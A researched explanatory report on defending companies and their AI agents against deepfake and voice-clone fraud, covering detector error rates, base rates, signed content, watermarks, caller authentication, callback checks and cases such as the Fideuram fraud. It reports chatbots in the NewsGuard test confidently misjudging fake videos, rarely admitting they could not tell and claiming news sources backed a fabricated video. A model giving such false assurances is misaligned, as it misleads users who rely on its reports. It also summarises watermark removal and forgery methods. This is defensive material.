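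That is a large improvement, and it shows that detectors don't have to be as fragile as the published ones. But the team designed both the detector and the test. Tau-Anchor's AUC was 94.1% on the team's own collection, compared with 71.5% on official statements from *DF26*. The strongest attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector, which most fraudsters won't have. However, one attack needed only the detector's scores and up to 1,000 attempts per clip, so a company has good reason to keep its scores private and limit attempts.

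### People and general-purpose models

A company might expect a large general-purpose model or an employee to do better than a specialised detector. Liang and colleagues tested all three on the same collection of crisis videos, so the results can be compared fairly. The 20 human reviewers could also answer "uncertain". The figure for real clips that Gemini flagged was calculated from its published accuracy.

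| Judge | Generated clips flagged | Real clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven specialised detectors, on average | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3–4% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52–55% | about 26% |
| People | 60% | 23% |

People caught the most fakes, but they also called almost a quarter of the real clips fake. A "generated" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 from a person and about 2 from Gemini, so both are weak evidence. GPT-5.5 called nearly everything real. When asked for a numerical rating, it ranked the fakes above the matching real clips 62% of the time, so its ratings held some information that its verdicts lacked. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.5 and the Gemini model and may do better.

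In *DF26*, an estimated 118 people, mostly students, recognised 53% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of the real clips. They flagged only 25% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a still picture, which is about the same as their rate for real clips. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% to 84% on those LTX clips, evidently because they picked up traces that people can't see.

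Machines outperform people more clearly on speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. They correctly identified 64% of genuine recordings, compared with 73% in a 2021 study, apparently because listeners had become more suspicious in general. A detector was right 94.5% of the time on the same task, but only about 84% of the time on two newer kinds of generator. People also struggle with still images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult. General-purpose models can compete with specialist detectors on still images. In the test of 17 image detectors, GPT-4o did better than 16 of them on the original files.

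The best-known test of whether chatbots can detect synthetic video comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's generator Sora and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They asked each chatbot two questions about every video, whether it was real and whether it was AI-generated. Grok failed to identify the fake in 95% of answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks left on, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The Decoder, a technology news site, presumed that the models tested were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

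NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures. It used no genuine videos, so the test can't show how often the chatbots would call a real video fake. The chatbots rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated content, doing so in 2.5% to 13% of tests, depending on the chatbot. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported a fabricated video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Gemini recognised all five pictures NewsGuard showed it from Google's own generator, but Google has a tool that reads an invisible watermark in such pictures, so Gemini may not have judged the pictures themselves.

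Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found chatbots making false statements about AI-generated images. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website debunked the same claims. The objection is a reasonable defence of the consumer product, but an agent usually reaches its model through a developer channel, and its owner may not have updated the model for months.

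### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic calls and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Synthetic | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

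Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses a form of Bayes' rule that gives this share directly, where p is the share of items that are synthetic, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine items that it flags:

share of alarms that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate on genuine calls to 0.5% would instead raise that share to 15%. A buyer should therefore ask first about false alarms on ordinary material, which can be frequent. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested image detectors on genuine smartphone photographs, and the detector that came closest to being usable still flagged 39% of them. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 genuine photographs would get 39,000 false alarms.

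Test collections can hide this problem, because they usually contain a much higher share of fakes than real life does. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open-source image detectors, 79% of the pictures are fake. A program that always answered "fake" would be right 79% of the time, and some of the open-source models gave that answer for almost every picture.

An alarm that is right 1.8% of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance that the call is synthetic 18-fold, from 0.1%. That is far too low for an agent to hang up or accuse anybody of fraud, but it may justify a small delay. The agent can continue with harmless parts of the call, hold back any action that would be hard to undo, and get evidence that doesn't depend on the sound.

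Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. If each extra check costs $5 and always gives the right answer, checking all 5,085 alarms costs $25,425, or about $280 for each synthetic call found. A company would pay that to stop a $50,000 fraudulent transfer, but not a $100 false refund.

The agent can also improve the odds that an alarm is correct by acting on alarms only where fraud is likely. Suppose all 100 synthetic calls are among 2,000 calls that ask to change payment details. Within that group, the same detector, with the same error rates, raises 90 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so almost half are correct. The share is higher because it excludes false alarms from the other 98,000 calls, none of which are synthetic.

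### Genuine pictures with false captions

So far, success has meant that a detector recognises synthetic media. An agent usually needs to know something else, such as whether a car was damaged last week. Sagar and colleagues tested whether image detectors help answer such questions.

The researchers used two collections of pictures with text. In MMFakeBench, most false items consist of a misleading or contradictory caption, often on an authentic picture. DGM4 has more altered pictures, including face swaps. The researchers built a fact-checking system in which a language model searches the web and examines the picture with tools. Two other agents, a sceptic and a supporter, then argue over the evidence, and another model gives the verdict. A second version of the system also received a detector's verdict and stated confidence.

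The table gives each system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system detects most of what it should and raises few false alarms.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five image detectors, each alone | 0.25–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checker with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checker without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The detectors scored low partly because they were tested on whether captions were true, which they were not built to judge. A detector can correctly identify a photograph as genuine but miss a false claim about where it came from. For example, a customer might send an insurer a real picture of last year's dent and claim that the damage is recent. Improving the detector would not help, because the picture is genuine and only the date is false.

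Even a perfect detector of synthetic media provides little evidence that a claim is true if most false claims don't use synthetic media. Suppose an insurer receives 500 true claims and 500 false ones, and 50 of the false ones use a synthetic picture. The detector flags those 50 and passes the other 950, of which 450 are false. A pass therefore raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:1 to only about 1.1:1.

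More surprisingly, adding a detector made the fact-checker worse. Sagar and colleagues trace one error, which began with a picture containing a realistic face swap that the detector classified as real with high confidence. The system then stopped examining the picture early and found text that was accurate in itself. Both debating agents cited the detector in their arguments, and the system wrongly concluded that the claim was real.

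The experiment doesn't prove that every detector would do this. The system received a verdict and a confidence level, and a version also given the detector's error rate on similar pictures might have relied on it less. The fact-checker was also far from perfect, especially on DGM4, and it could use news archives, which don't exist for a private invoice or a dented bumper. Still, a payment agent could easily make the same error.

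### A cheap filter or false assurance

The case for using detectors even though they miss some fakes is that they cost little to run on every call and file, and many fraudsters will use whatever tool is at hand without altering its output to evade a particular detector. In the example of 100,000 calls, a detector followed by a reliable second check would stop 90 of the 100 synthetic callers and leave about 95% of genuine callers undisturbed.

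The objection is that people and agents rely on passes as well as alarms. Suppose that in the case of the $50,000 request, every fake uses a cloned voice and every genuine request uses a human one. With the error rates from the example, the detector passes 95% of genuine calls and 10% of fakes. A genuine call is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a fake, so a pass raises the odds that the request is genuine from 4:1 to 38:1. But if the cloned voice comes from a new generator whose fakes the detector flags no more often than genuine speech, a pass leaves the odds at 4:1. The agent can't tell from the pass which odds apply.

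As with voice matches, an agent can add a check when the detector flags something as synthetic, but it should never skip a check because the detector flagged nothing. The detector would then matter mainly for requests the agent normally acts on without confirmation.

Even with this rule, a manager who sees a detector advertised as 95% accurate may decide to save money by no longer phoning suppliers back. The company would also have to keep testing the detector on recent fakes sent through its own phone lines and upload pages, because the fakes it misses raise no alarm.

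## Signed recordings, watermarks and caller authentication

Detectors look for traces that a forger left by accident, but software can also check marks that people and companies add to a file or call to show where it came from. A camera can digitally sign a photograph, an AI company can hide a watermark in the pictures its software generates, and a phone company can vouch for a caller's number. These marks are harder to imitate than a familiar voice or logo, but each one can confirm only a narrow fact about the origin of the file or call.

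### How a camera signs a picture

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard. According to its specification, *Content Credentials*, a record contains assertions, which are statements such as "this camera took the picture". A claim gathers the assertions, and the camera or editing program signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which is usually stored in the file.

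Signing relies on a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method it is impractical to make a second file with the same hash. The camera combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that stays in the device, to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A toy version of RSA, one method of signing, shows how this works. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides also use the number 33. If the picture's hash is 4, the camera raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the agent raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the picture so that its hash is 5, the signature still gives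 4 and the check fails. Real keys are so long that nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one.

### From a signature to a name

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the agent also needs a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that the key belongs to a particular company or device. Another authority may have certified that one, so the agent follows the chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites (C2PA, 2025). C2PA publishes an official list of trusted authorities, and its security guidance lets users add other authorities. A company could therefore add one that issues certificates to its suppliers.

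The C2PA specification sets the order in which software checks a file. The software finds the current manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the certificate has been revoked. Next, it checks the assertions and the records of any earlier files used to make this one. Finally, it checks that the content matches what was signed.

If every check passes, the holder of a trusted certificate signed the file and nobody has changed it since. The agent still has to compare the signer's name with the one it expected. A criminal who obtains a certificate for his own firm can validly sign an invoice with another company's logo, and software that shows only a green tick would hide the mismatch.

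A valid signature also provides little evidence of what was in front of the lens. If somebody photographs a fake image on a screen, the camera signs the photograph, and the signature correctly identifies the camera that took it. An insurer may find the signed date more useful, because it could reveal that a customer photographed a dent a year before the accident he is claiming for.

### Why so many genuine files are unsigned

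Signing has spread to ordinary devices only recently. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones began signing photographs in 2025. Platforms such as LinkedIn and TikTok read the credentials in some uploads to label AI-generated material. Older devices don't sign files, and many websites and messaging services remove metadata, including the manifest, when they process a file.

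A forger can also remove a manifest that identifies a picture as AI-generated, for example by taking a screenshot. A file may therefore lack a signature because it came from an old phone, passed through a messaging app or is fraudulent, and the file alone won't show which.

### When Nikon's cameras signed fakes

In August 2025, Nikon added a signing service to its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and others who needed a high level of trust. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure feature could make it sign an image from another camera. A public checking website accepted the result as genuine, according to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*.

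That first fake was a photograph of a screenshot. Horshack, whose account appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, had also claimed that the camera would sign any digital image, and he then demonstrated this with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed version was an exact digital copy of the generated picture.

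The signatures were valid because a real Nikon camera had made them with a real key. But before signing, the camera had accepted image data that its own sensor hadn't captured, much as an identity-checking app accepts an injected selfie. Anyone checking the signature afterwards couldn't detect this.

Withdrawing trust was slow. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel explains that this only stopped users from installing new certificates. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking websites still accepted the fakes.

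One possible reason is that C2PA's security guidance allows a camera or program to fetch the certificate's status when it signs, so that the checker doesn't have to. A checker that relied on that stored status would miss a later revocation. An agent should therefore look up the current status before it acts on a signed file.

The guidance also allows an authority to revoke only the signatures made after a given time. If a thief copied a company's key on 10 March, the authority could revoke everything signed with it from that day on and leave earlier signatures valid, as long as a trusted time-stamp confirmed their dates. That wouldn't have helped Nikon much, because the flaw had probably been there since the launch.

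### How a watermark works

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, so it can survive when a website removes the metadata. In a simple version, a secret key divides the pixels at random into two halves. The generator adds 1 to the brightness of every pixel in the first half and subtracts 1 from the brightness of every pixel in the second. The detector, which has the key, subtracts the total brightness of the second half from that of the first and divides the result by the total number of pixels.

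In an unmarked picture, light and dark areas fall about equally in both halves, so the result is close to 0. In a marked one, it is close to 1. If the picture has a million pixels and their brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the result typically varies by chance by:

50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05

A result of 1 is 20 times as large, so chance can't plausibly explain it, but a viewer won't notice a one-step change in brightness.

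Google's SynthID uses trained models instead of a fixed pattern. An encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and a detector recognises them. Other systems put the watermark in the random noise that an image generator starts from. To read it, the detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise.

A watermark is evidence that a particular company's AI produced or altered the content. It doesn't show that anyone is lying, because an honest supplier may have used AI to redesign its invoices.

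A missing watermark is weaker evidence than a detected one, because cameras and many generators don't add watermarks. Suppose 60% of fake pictures come from generators that add a watermark, and 90% of those marks survive until the agent sees them. Then 54% of fakes have a readable mark and 46% don't. If no genuine picture has one, a genuine picture is about 2.2 times as likely as a fake to be unmarked (100% divided by 46%). If forgers choose other generators or remove the marks, so that only 5% of fakes still have one, the ratio falls to 1.05 and a missing mark is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine.

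### Removing and forging watermarks

Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) distinguishes between removing a watermark, so that a synthetic picture passes as unmarked, and forging one, so that the detector wrongly attributes a picture to AI. An attacker may be able to remove a mark by having another AI model redraw the picture. Both attacks are much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without its mark.

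*PGID* (2026) tested a removal attack on several watermarks hidden in the starting noise. After the attack, the standard detectors found almost none of them except T2SMark, which was usually still detectable. However, T2SMark's hidden message, which could identify the user or the model, came back with only about half its bits right, the same as guessing.

*MarkNull* (2026) tried to remove SynthID watermarks from 20 pictures made by Google's Imagen 3. The watermark withstood one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate. Google hasn't published the detection code, so the researchers had to check for the watermark through Gemini, which may have missed some that were still there. The result is still a good reason not to treat a picture as genuine just because SynthID found nothing.

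In *PGID*, detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged watermarks. According to a survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), an attacker can transfer the watermark from a marked picture to a clean one, or generate a new picture that inherits it. The second method works because the watermark is in the noise from which the picture is generated and doesn't depend on what the picture shows. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) found that an attacker may need only one marked picture to copy from.

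Someone could forge a watermark to get a genuine picture rejected, though it would be little use for submitting a fake. For example, a garage owner might add one to a customer's photograph of bad repair work to discredit it, and an agent that refuses every watermarked picture would then reject the photograph.

Better detectors can counter some of these attacks. *PGID* proposes a different way of working backwards to the noise. The method found nearly 100% of the watermarks that attackers had tried to remove, and a variant of it accepted fewer forgeries. Attackers who know about these methods may find ways around them, as they have with detectors of synthetic media.

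### What a phone company vouches for

Callers can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is called spoofing. American phone companies try to limit spoofing with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts signs a statement about the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature through a chain of certificates. The statement has one of three levels, A, B or C. The shares in the table come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, except the last, which is the remainder.

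| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls received |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 30.1% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 3.3% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.3% |
| Unsigned | Nothing | 58.3% |

None of the levels identifies the speaker. A criminal who rents a phone number in the ordinary way has the right to use it, so a call with a cloned voice can arrive with an A. The level helps the payment agent only if the number also matches the one in the company's supplier file. Even then, it shows only that the call came from the supplier's line, which a dishonest employee or someone who has taken over the supplier's phone account could be using.

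Honest callers may also get a low level or none. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, notes that a business can legally display its main number when it calls from another line. Signatures also disappear when a call passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology. TransNexus suspects that some phone companies route calls this way to hide their role in the calls.

How often a call keeps its signature depends on its route. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that 86% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2024, while the signed share between smaller carriers fell by nearly a quarter. TransNexus collects its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products, which may explain why its overall figure is much lower. Its latest monthly report, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, still includes robocalls that arrived signed.

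An A-level attestation has also become less reassuring. In its 2026 report, TNS blames poor signing by smaller carriers and the use of SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and make outside calls look like ordinary mobile calls. A phone company may then sign a call in good faith for a customer who is relaying someone else's fraud.

Suppose 30% of the supplier's genuine calls arrive with an A for the number on file, and 1% of fakes do. Then 70% of genuine calls and 99% of fakes lack an A, a ratio of about 0.7. A missing A would therefore lower the odds that the $50,000 request is genuine from 4:1 to 2.8:1. That is a reason for a little more care, but an agent that hung up on every call without an A would reject 70% of the supplier's genuine calls.

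### What European law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Since 2 December, the requirement has also covered systems that were already on the market. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, violators risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished.

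Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), providers can mark AI-generated content with watermarks, metadata or other methods, as long as the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark. *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes the legal requirement more narrowly, as an invisible watermark.

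The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must generally use both signed metadata and a watermark, because officials concluded that no single technique meets all four requirements, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA's technology fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

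For now, an agent looking for watermarks has to try each provider's detector, so a result of "no watermark found" applies only to the detectors it tried. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a shared method, such as a readable signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

The rules also don't cover everything agents receive. They are meant to protect people from deception, so the Commission's guidelines exclude output that one machine sends to another for automatic processing and that no person sees. An AI system could probably generate an unmarked invoice solely for another company's payment agent and still comply. The guidelines also exclude source code, although OpenAI has said it will watermark both text and code generated in the EU (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*).

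The larger gap is that criminals can avoid marking their fakes. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems, but anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can switch off the marking or use a version from before the law. As honest companies comply, more harmless synthetic content will be marked, but fakes made for fraud may still not be.

Another part of Article 50 may help agents more. It requires an AI agent that deals directly with a person to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, as Faegre Drinker explains. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold verifiable records of who an agent is and what it is authorized to do. A customer's bot could then prove to a bank over the phone whom it represents, which its synthetic voice can't do.

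### When a missing signature matters

Suppose an insurer's AI agent receives a video of a flooded warehouse, apparently from a surveyor the insurer often uses. The video has no signature. As in the payment example, the odds that it is genuine start at 4 to 1.

This surveyor's camera app signs every video, and 98% of the genuine ones reach the insurer with the signature intact. A forger needs a stolen key to sign in the surveyor's name, so 99% of fakes arrive without a valid signature. The chance of having no valid signature is 2% for a genuine video and 99% for a fake, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 50. If a video has no valid signature, the odds that it is genuine fall from 4:1 to about 1:12. Out of 1,000 such videos, 800 would be genuine and 200 fake, and 16 of the genuine videos and 198 of the fakes would have no valid signature.

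A second surveyor has never signed her videos. Fakes that use her name are also unsigned, so the missing signature leaves the odds at 4:1.

| Source and route | Unsigned if genuine | Unsigned if fake | Odds that an unsigned video is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always signs, sent directly | 2% | 99% | about 1:12 |
| Always signs, sent through an app that usually removes signatures | 95% | 99% | about 3.8:1 |
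| Never signs | 100% | 100% | 4:1 |

The middle row shows why the agent has to know how the video reached it. If the first surveyor had sent it through a messaging app, the missing signature would be almost no evidence of a fake, and the agent could ask him to upload the original file, which a genuine surveyor can usually do in a few minutes.

The insurer should keep its own record of which senders sign their files and how those files arrive. If a video arrives unsigned with a message saying "our signing app is down this week", the insurer shouldn't accept that explanation, because it comes from the same sender as the video.

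Forgers can respond by impersonating the second surveyor, because nobody expects her videos to be signed. Fakes would then make up a larger share of the videos in her name, and her starting odds would fall below 4:1 even though she had done nothing differently. The insurer could fix this by giving her the signing app.

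## Confirming a request through a separate channel

If a file has no usable signature and the voice on the line could be a clone, the payment agent can still ask the supplier to confirm the request. Separate-channel confirmation means checking a request over a route that the requester neither chose nor controls. The company must take the contact details for that route from a record it made before the request arrived. A phone number in the caller's message does not qualify, however official it looks, because a fraudster would give a number he answers himself.

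### Calling back

When a caller claiming to represent a supplier asks for $50,000 to go to a new account, the agent ends the call without promising anything. It looks up the supplier's phone number in the company's own file, checks that nobody has changed it recently, and dials it. It asks for someone authorized to change bank details under the two companies' agreement. The agent has that person state the new account number, because a busy employee might simply agree if the agent read it out and asked whether it was right. A program then compares the answer with the request.

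Banca Valsabbina (2025), an Italian bank, advises customers who are in doubt to hang up and call an official number taken from a safe source, such as a website or official documents.

Comparing a caller's number with the published one doesn't confirm who is calling, because the displayed number can be faked. Italy's state police, the Polizia di Stato, describe callers who fake the number of a real police office and then invite the victim to check it against the one published online. Faking a number doesn't redirect calls made to it, so a victim who hung up and dialled the published number would normally reach the real office.

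A fraudster can defeat a proper call-back only by taking over the supplier's phone line, getting help from the person who answers it, or changing the phone number on file beforehand. The company still needs to ask the bank who owns the account, because an honest employee at the supplier could confirm a wrong account number by mistake.

An unexpected AI voice asking about bank details may itself sound like fraud to the supplier. A careful supplier would refuse to answer and phone the company on the number it has on file. The company should make sure that whoever takes that call can find the open request.

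### Where the number came from

An agent that can search the web may break the rule without anyone noticing. Suppose the supplier's file has no phone number, so the agent searches for one. A fraudster who expected this could have published a directory entry with the supplier's name and his own number. The agent calls him, and he confirms the request. Banca Valsabbina's advice to use a website is safer for a customer who types in a familiar address than for an agent that takes the number from whatever page a search returns.

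Made-up figures illustrate how much the source of the phone number matters. Suppose, as in the first example of Bayes' rule, that a call to the number on file confirms every genuine request and wrongly confirms 5% of fakes. If the agent instead searches for the number, and fraudsters have planted the one it finds in 40% of fake cases, calling it wrongly confirms those 40% plus 5% of the other 60%, or 43% of fakes in all.

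| Source of the number | Fakes confirmed | Odds that a confirmed request is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier file | 5% | 80:1 |
| Web search | 43% | about 9:1 |
| The caller | 100% | 4:1 |

In the last row the agent has made a phone call and learned nothing.

A conference link from the requester has the same defect. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recalls a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company $25 million. An employee rightly suspected that a message about a confidential transaction was phishing, but was then invited to a video conference that removed the suspicion. A deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request on the call. According to PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting*, the fraudsters also faked colleagues, using footage from online conferences and company meetings. An agent that wants a video call should send its own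 invitation to an address already on file.

The rule also has limits, because an old record can be wrong. A fraudster could report a new phone number and wait a month before asking for the bank change, so that his number predates the request. The company therefore has to protect the phone number as carefully as the bank account, by confirming any change through the previous number. A new supplier has no previous number, so the company has to rely on something like a signed contract or an introduction by a person it already knows.

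Insiders are harder to deal with because they may control the record or the people it leads to. In April 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges accusing three former senior employees of Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary of diverting more than $20 million through four connected frauds. *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, published by Frank on Fraud, reports that one of the frauds involved collecting the salary of a worker who had moved away. When the personnel department asked for an exit interview, the accused employees allegedly had a stand-in impersonate the worker by phone and later used AI. These are allegations, and the details of the salary fraud come from a blog, but they illustrate why a company should not let the people it is checking supply the contact.

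### Live challenges

Before hanging up, an agent can test the caller by asking for something that a voice or face generator may handle badly, such as whispering a sentence, singing a line or moving a hand slowly across the face. Voice-cloning software trained mainly on ordinary speech may produce a poor whisper. Face-swapping software has to redraw the face around each finger in real time.

A fraudster who is asked to perform a task during a call, such as whispering, needs software that can fake it live or a way to avoid it. He might blame a bad connection or switch off the camera. The agent also has to judge the response, which is subject to the same weaknesses as detectors, and a telephone line may remove the details that would reveal a fake whisper.

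In this invented example, 90% of genuine callers and 30% of clones complete a challenge convincingly and, as in earlier examples, every fake uses a clone. Success is three times as likely from a genuine caller, so it raises the odds that the $50,000 request is genuine from 4:1 to 12:1. Failure is seven times as likely from a clone (70% against 10%), so it lowers the odds to 4:7. If clones from a newer generator succeed 80% of the time, success raises the odds only to 4.5:1.

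An agent can instead ask about something that only the right person should know. This works however good the clone is, but it fails if the fraudster has read the supplier's email. Both kinds of challenge also take place on a call that the requester started, so neither is a good replacement for the call-back. A failed challenge is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud, because a customer's legitimate AI assistant would probably fail a singing test too.

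### Apps, passkeys and signed approvals

A company can also send the request to an app where the approver is already logged in. The approver opens the app, reads the amount and payee, and accepts or refuses. A cloned voice cannot approve the payment, so a fraudster needs the approver's login or unlocked phone, or has to get the approver to accept. Some fraudsters send repeated requests until the approver gets tired and taps "yes", so the app should limit repeated requests and require the approver to enter a detail from the payment, such as the last four digits of the account.

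A passkey makes a login harder to steal. It is a private key that a person's phone or computer uses in place of a password. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the user unlocks the device, and the device signs the number together with the website's address. An old signature is useless because the number has changed, and a fake website can't use the passkey because its address is different.

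Logging in with a passkey doesn't show that the person approved a particular payment. If malicious software takes over the session afterwards, it could change the account number. A signed payment approval protects against this because the signature covers the amount and the payee. The approver's device might sign a message such as "pay $50,000 to account 4471, request 381". If anyone changes the account or the amount later, the signature no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. Including the request number stops a fraudster from using the same approval twice.

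When a payment requires a manager's digital signature, a fraudster needs the signing key, a device that displays one payee and signs for another, or a manager who believes the story. Deceiving the manager is probably the easiest. The signature shows that the manager wants to pay an account, but not that the supplier owns it. To change a supplier's bank details, the company therefore needs the supplier to sign the new account number with a key the supplier registered earlier.

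### A second approver

Some companies require two people to approve a large payment. A program holds the payment until both have approved it, so one dishonest or deceived employee can't send the money alone. But the second approver has to look at separate evidence. If the first approver forwards the fraudster's email and the second relies on it, that one email can deceive both. A later section calculates how much protection two such approvals provide.

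In one large Italian case, the fraudsters appear to have prepared the second person in advance.

### How €95 million left Fideuram

Fideuram is the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that a call followed from someone who sounded like a senior partner at a law firm. The callers had cloned the lawyer's voice. Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers, which came to about €95 million.

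According to Il Post, which follows the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, which accounted for the oddities in the story. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. The account details then came in emails that seemed to be from the law firm.

Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, gives more detail from a Milan court's seizure decree, which records investigators' reconstruction of events rather than a trial verdict. In this account, the WhatsApp message didn't come from the number Molesini had for the chief executive, but its familiar tone persuaded him. He also received a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's leaders.

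Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of finance got his own WhatsApp message, supposedly from the company's chief executive, saying that Molesini would be in touch about urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini then really did ask for the transfers, so the request was genuine in that sense, and each man's information seemed to support the other's.

The first €4.98 million left on 23 February, the day of the first message. Six more transfers followed the next day, and another four, totalling €42.6 million, on 25 February. That day a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. A waiting period alone might not have saved the money, because the Portuguese bank could only question payments it had already received. Someone at Fideuram would have had to use that time to call Intesa's chief executive on the number Molesini already had.

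The reports differ on how much money was recovered. Reuters gives about €53 million recovered and about €36 million missing, which together fall €6 million short of the total. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. Williams gives €42.6 million returned, €13.1 million frozen in Portugal and about €39.5 million missing. Prosecutors are investigating a 48-year-old man but, according to Reuters, no Fideuram executives. il Giornale also reports Milan investigations into two more bank frauds that used cloned voices, one of about €24 million and one of about €2 million, with no known connection between the three frauds.

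The table applies each method to the Fideuram case. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the fraud.

| Method | What the fraudsters would have had to control | Likely effect at Fideuram |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Intesa's chief executive on his known number | His phone or his cooperation | Would probably have stopped the fraud |
| Approval by Molesini in an app | Nothing beyond Molesini's belief | None, because he would have approved |
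| Payment order signed by Intesa's chief executive | His key | Would probably have stopped the fraud |
| Second approver at Fideuram | The second approver's belief | None, if a fake message had prepared that person |
| Live challenge to the "lawyer" | Software able to do the task | Uncertain |

### The $129 million indictment

American prosecutors describe a similar method in a case that has not yet gone to trial. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (November 2026) announced the unsealing of an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for what most reports of the case call AI. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending.

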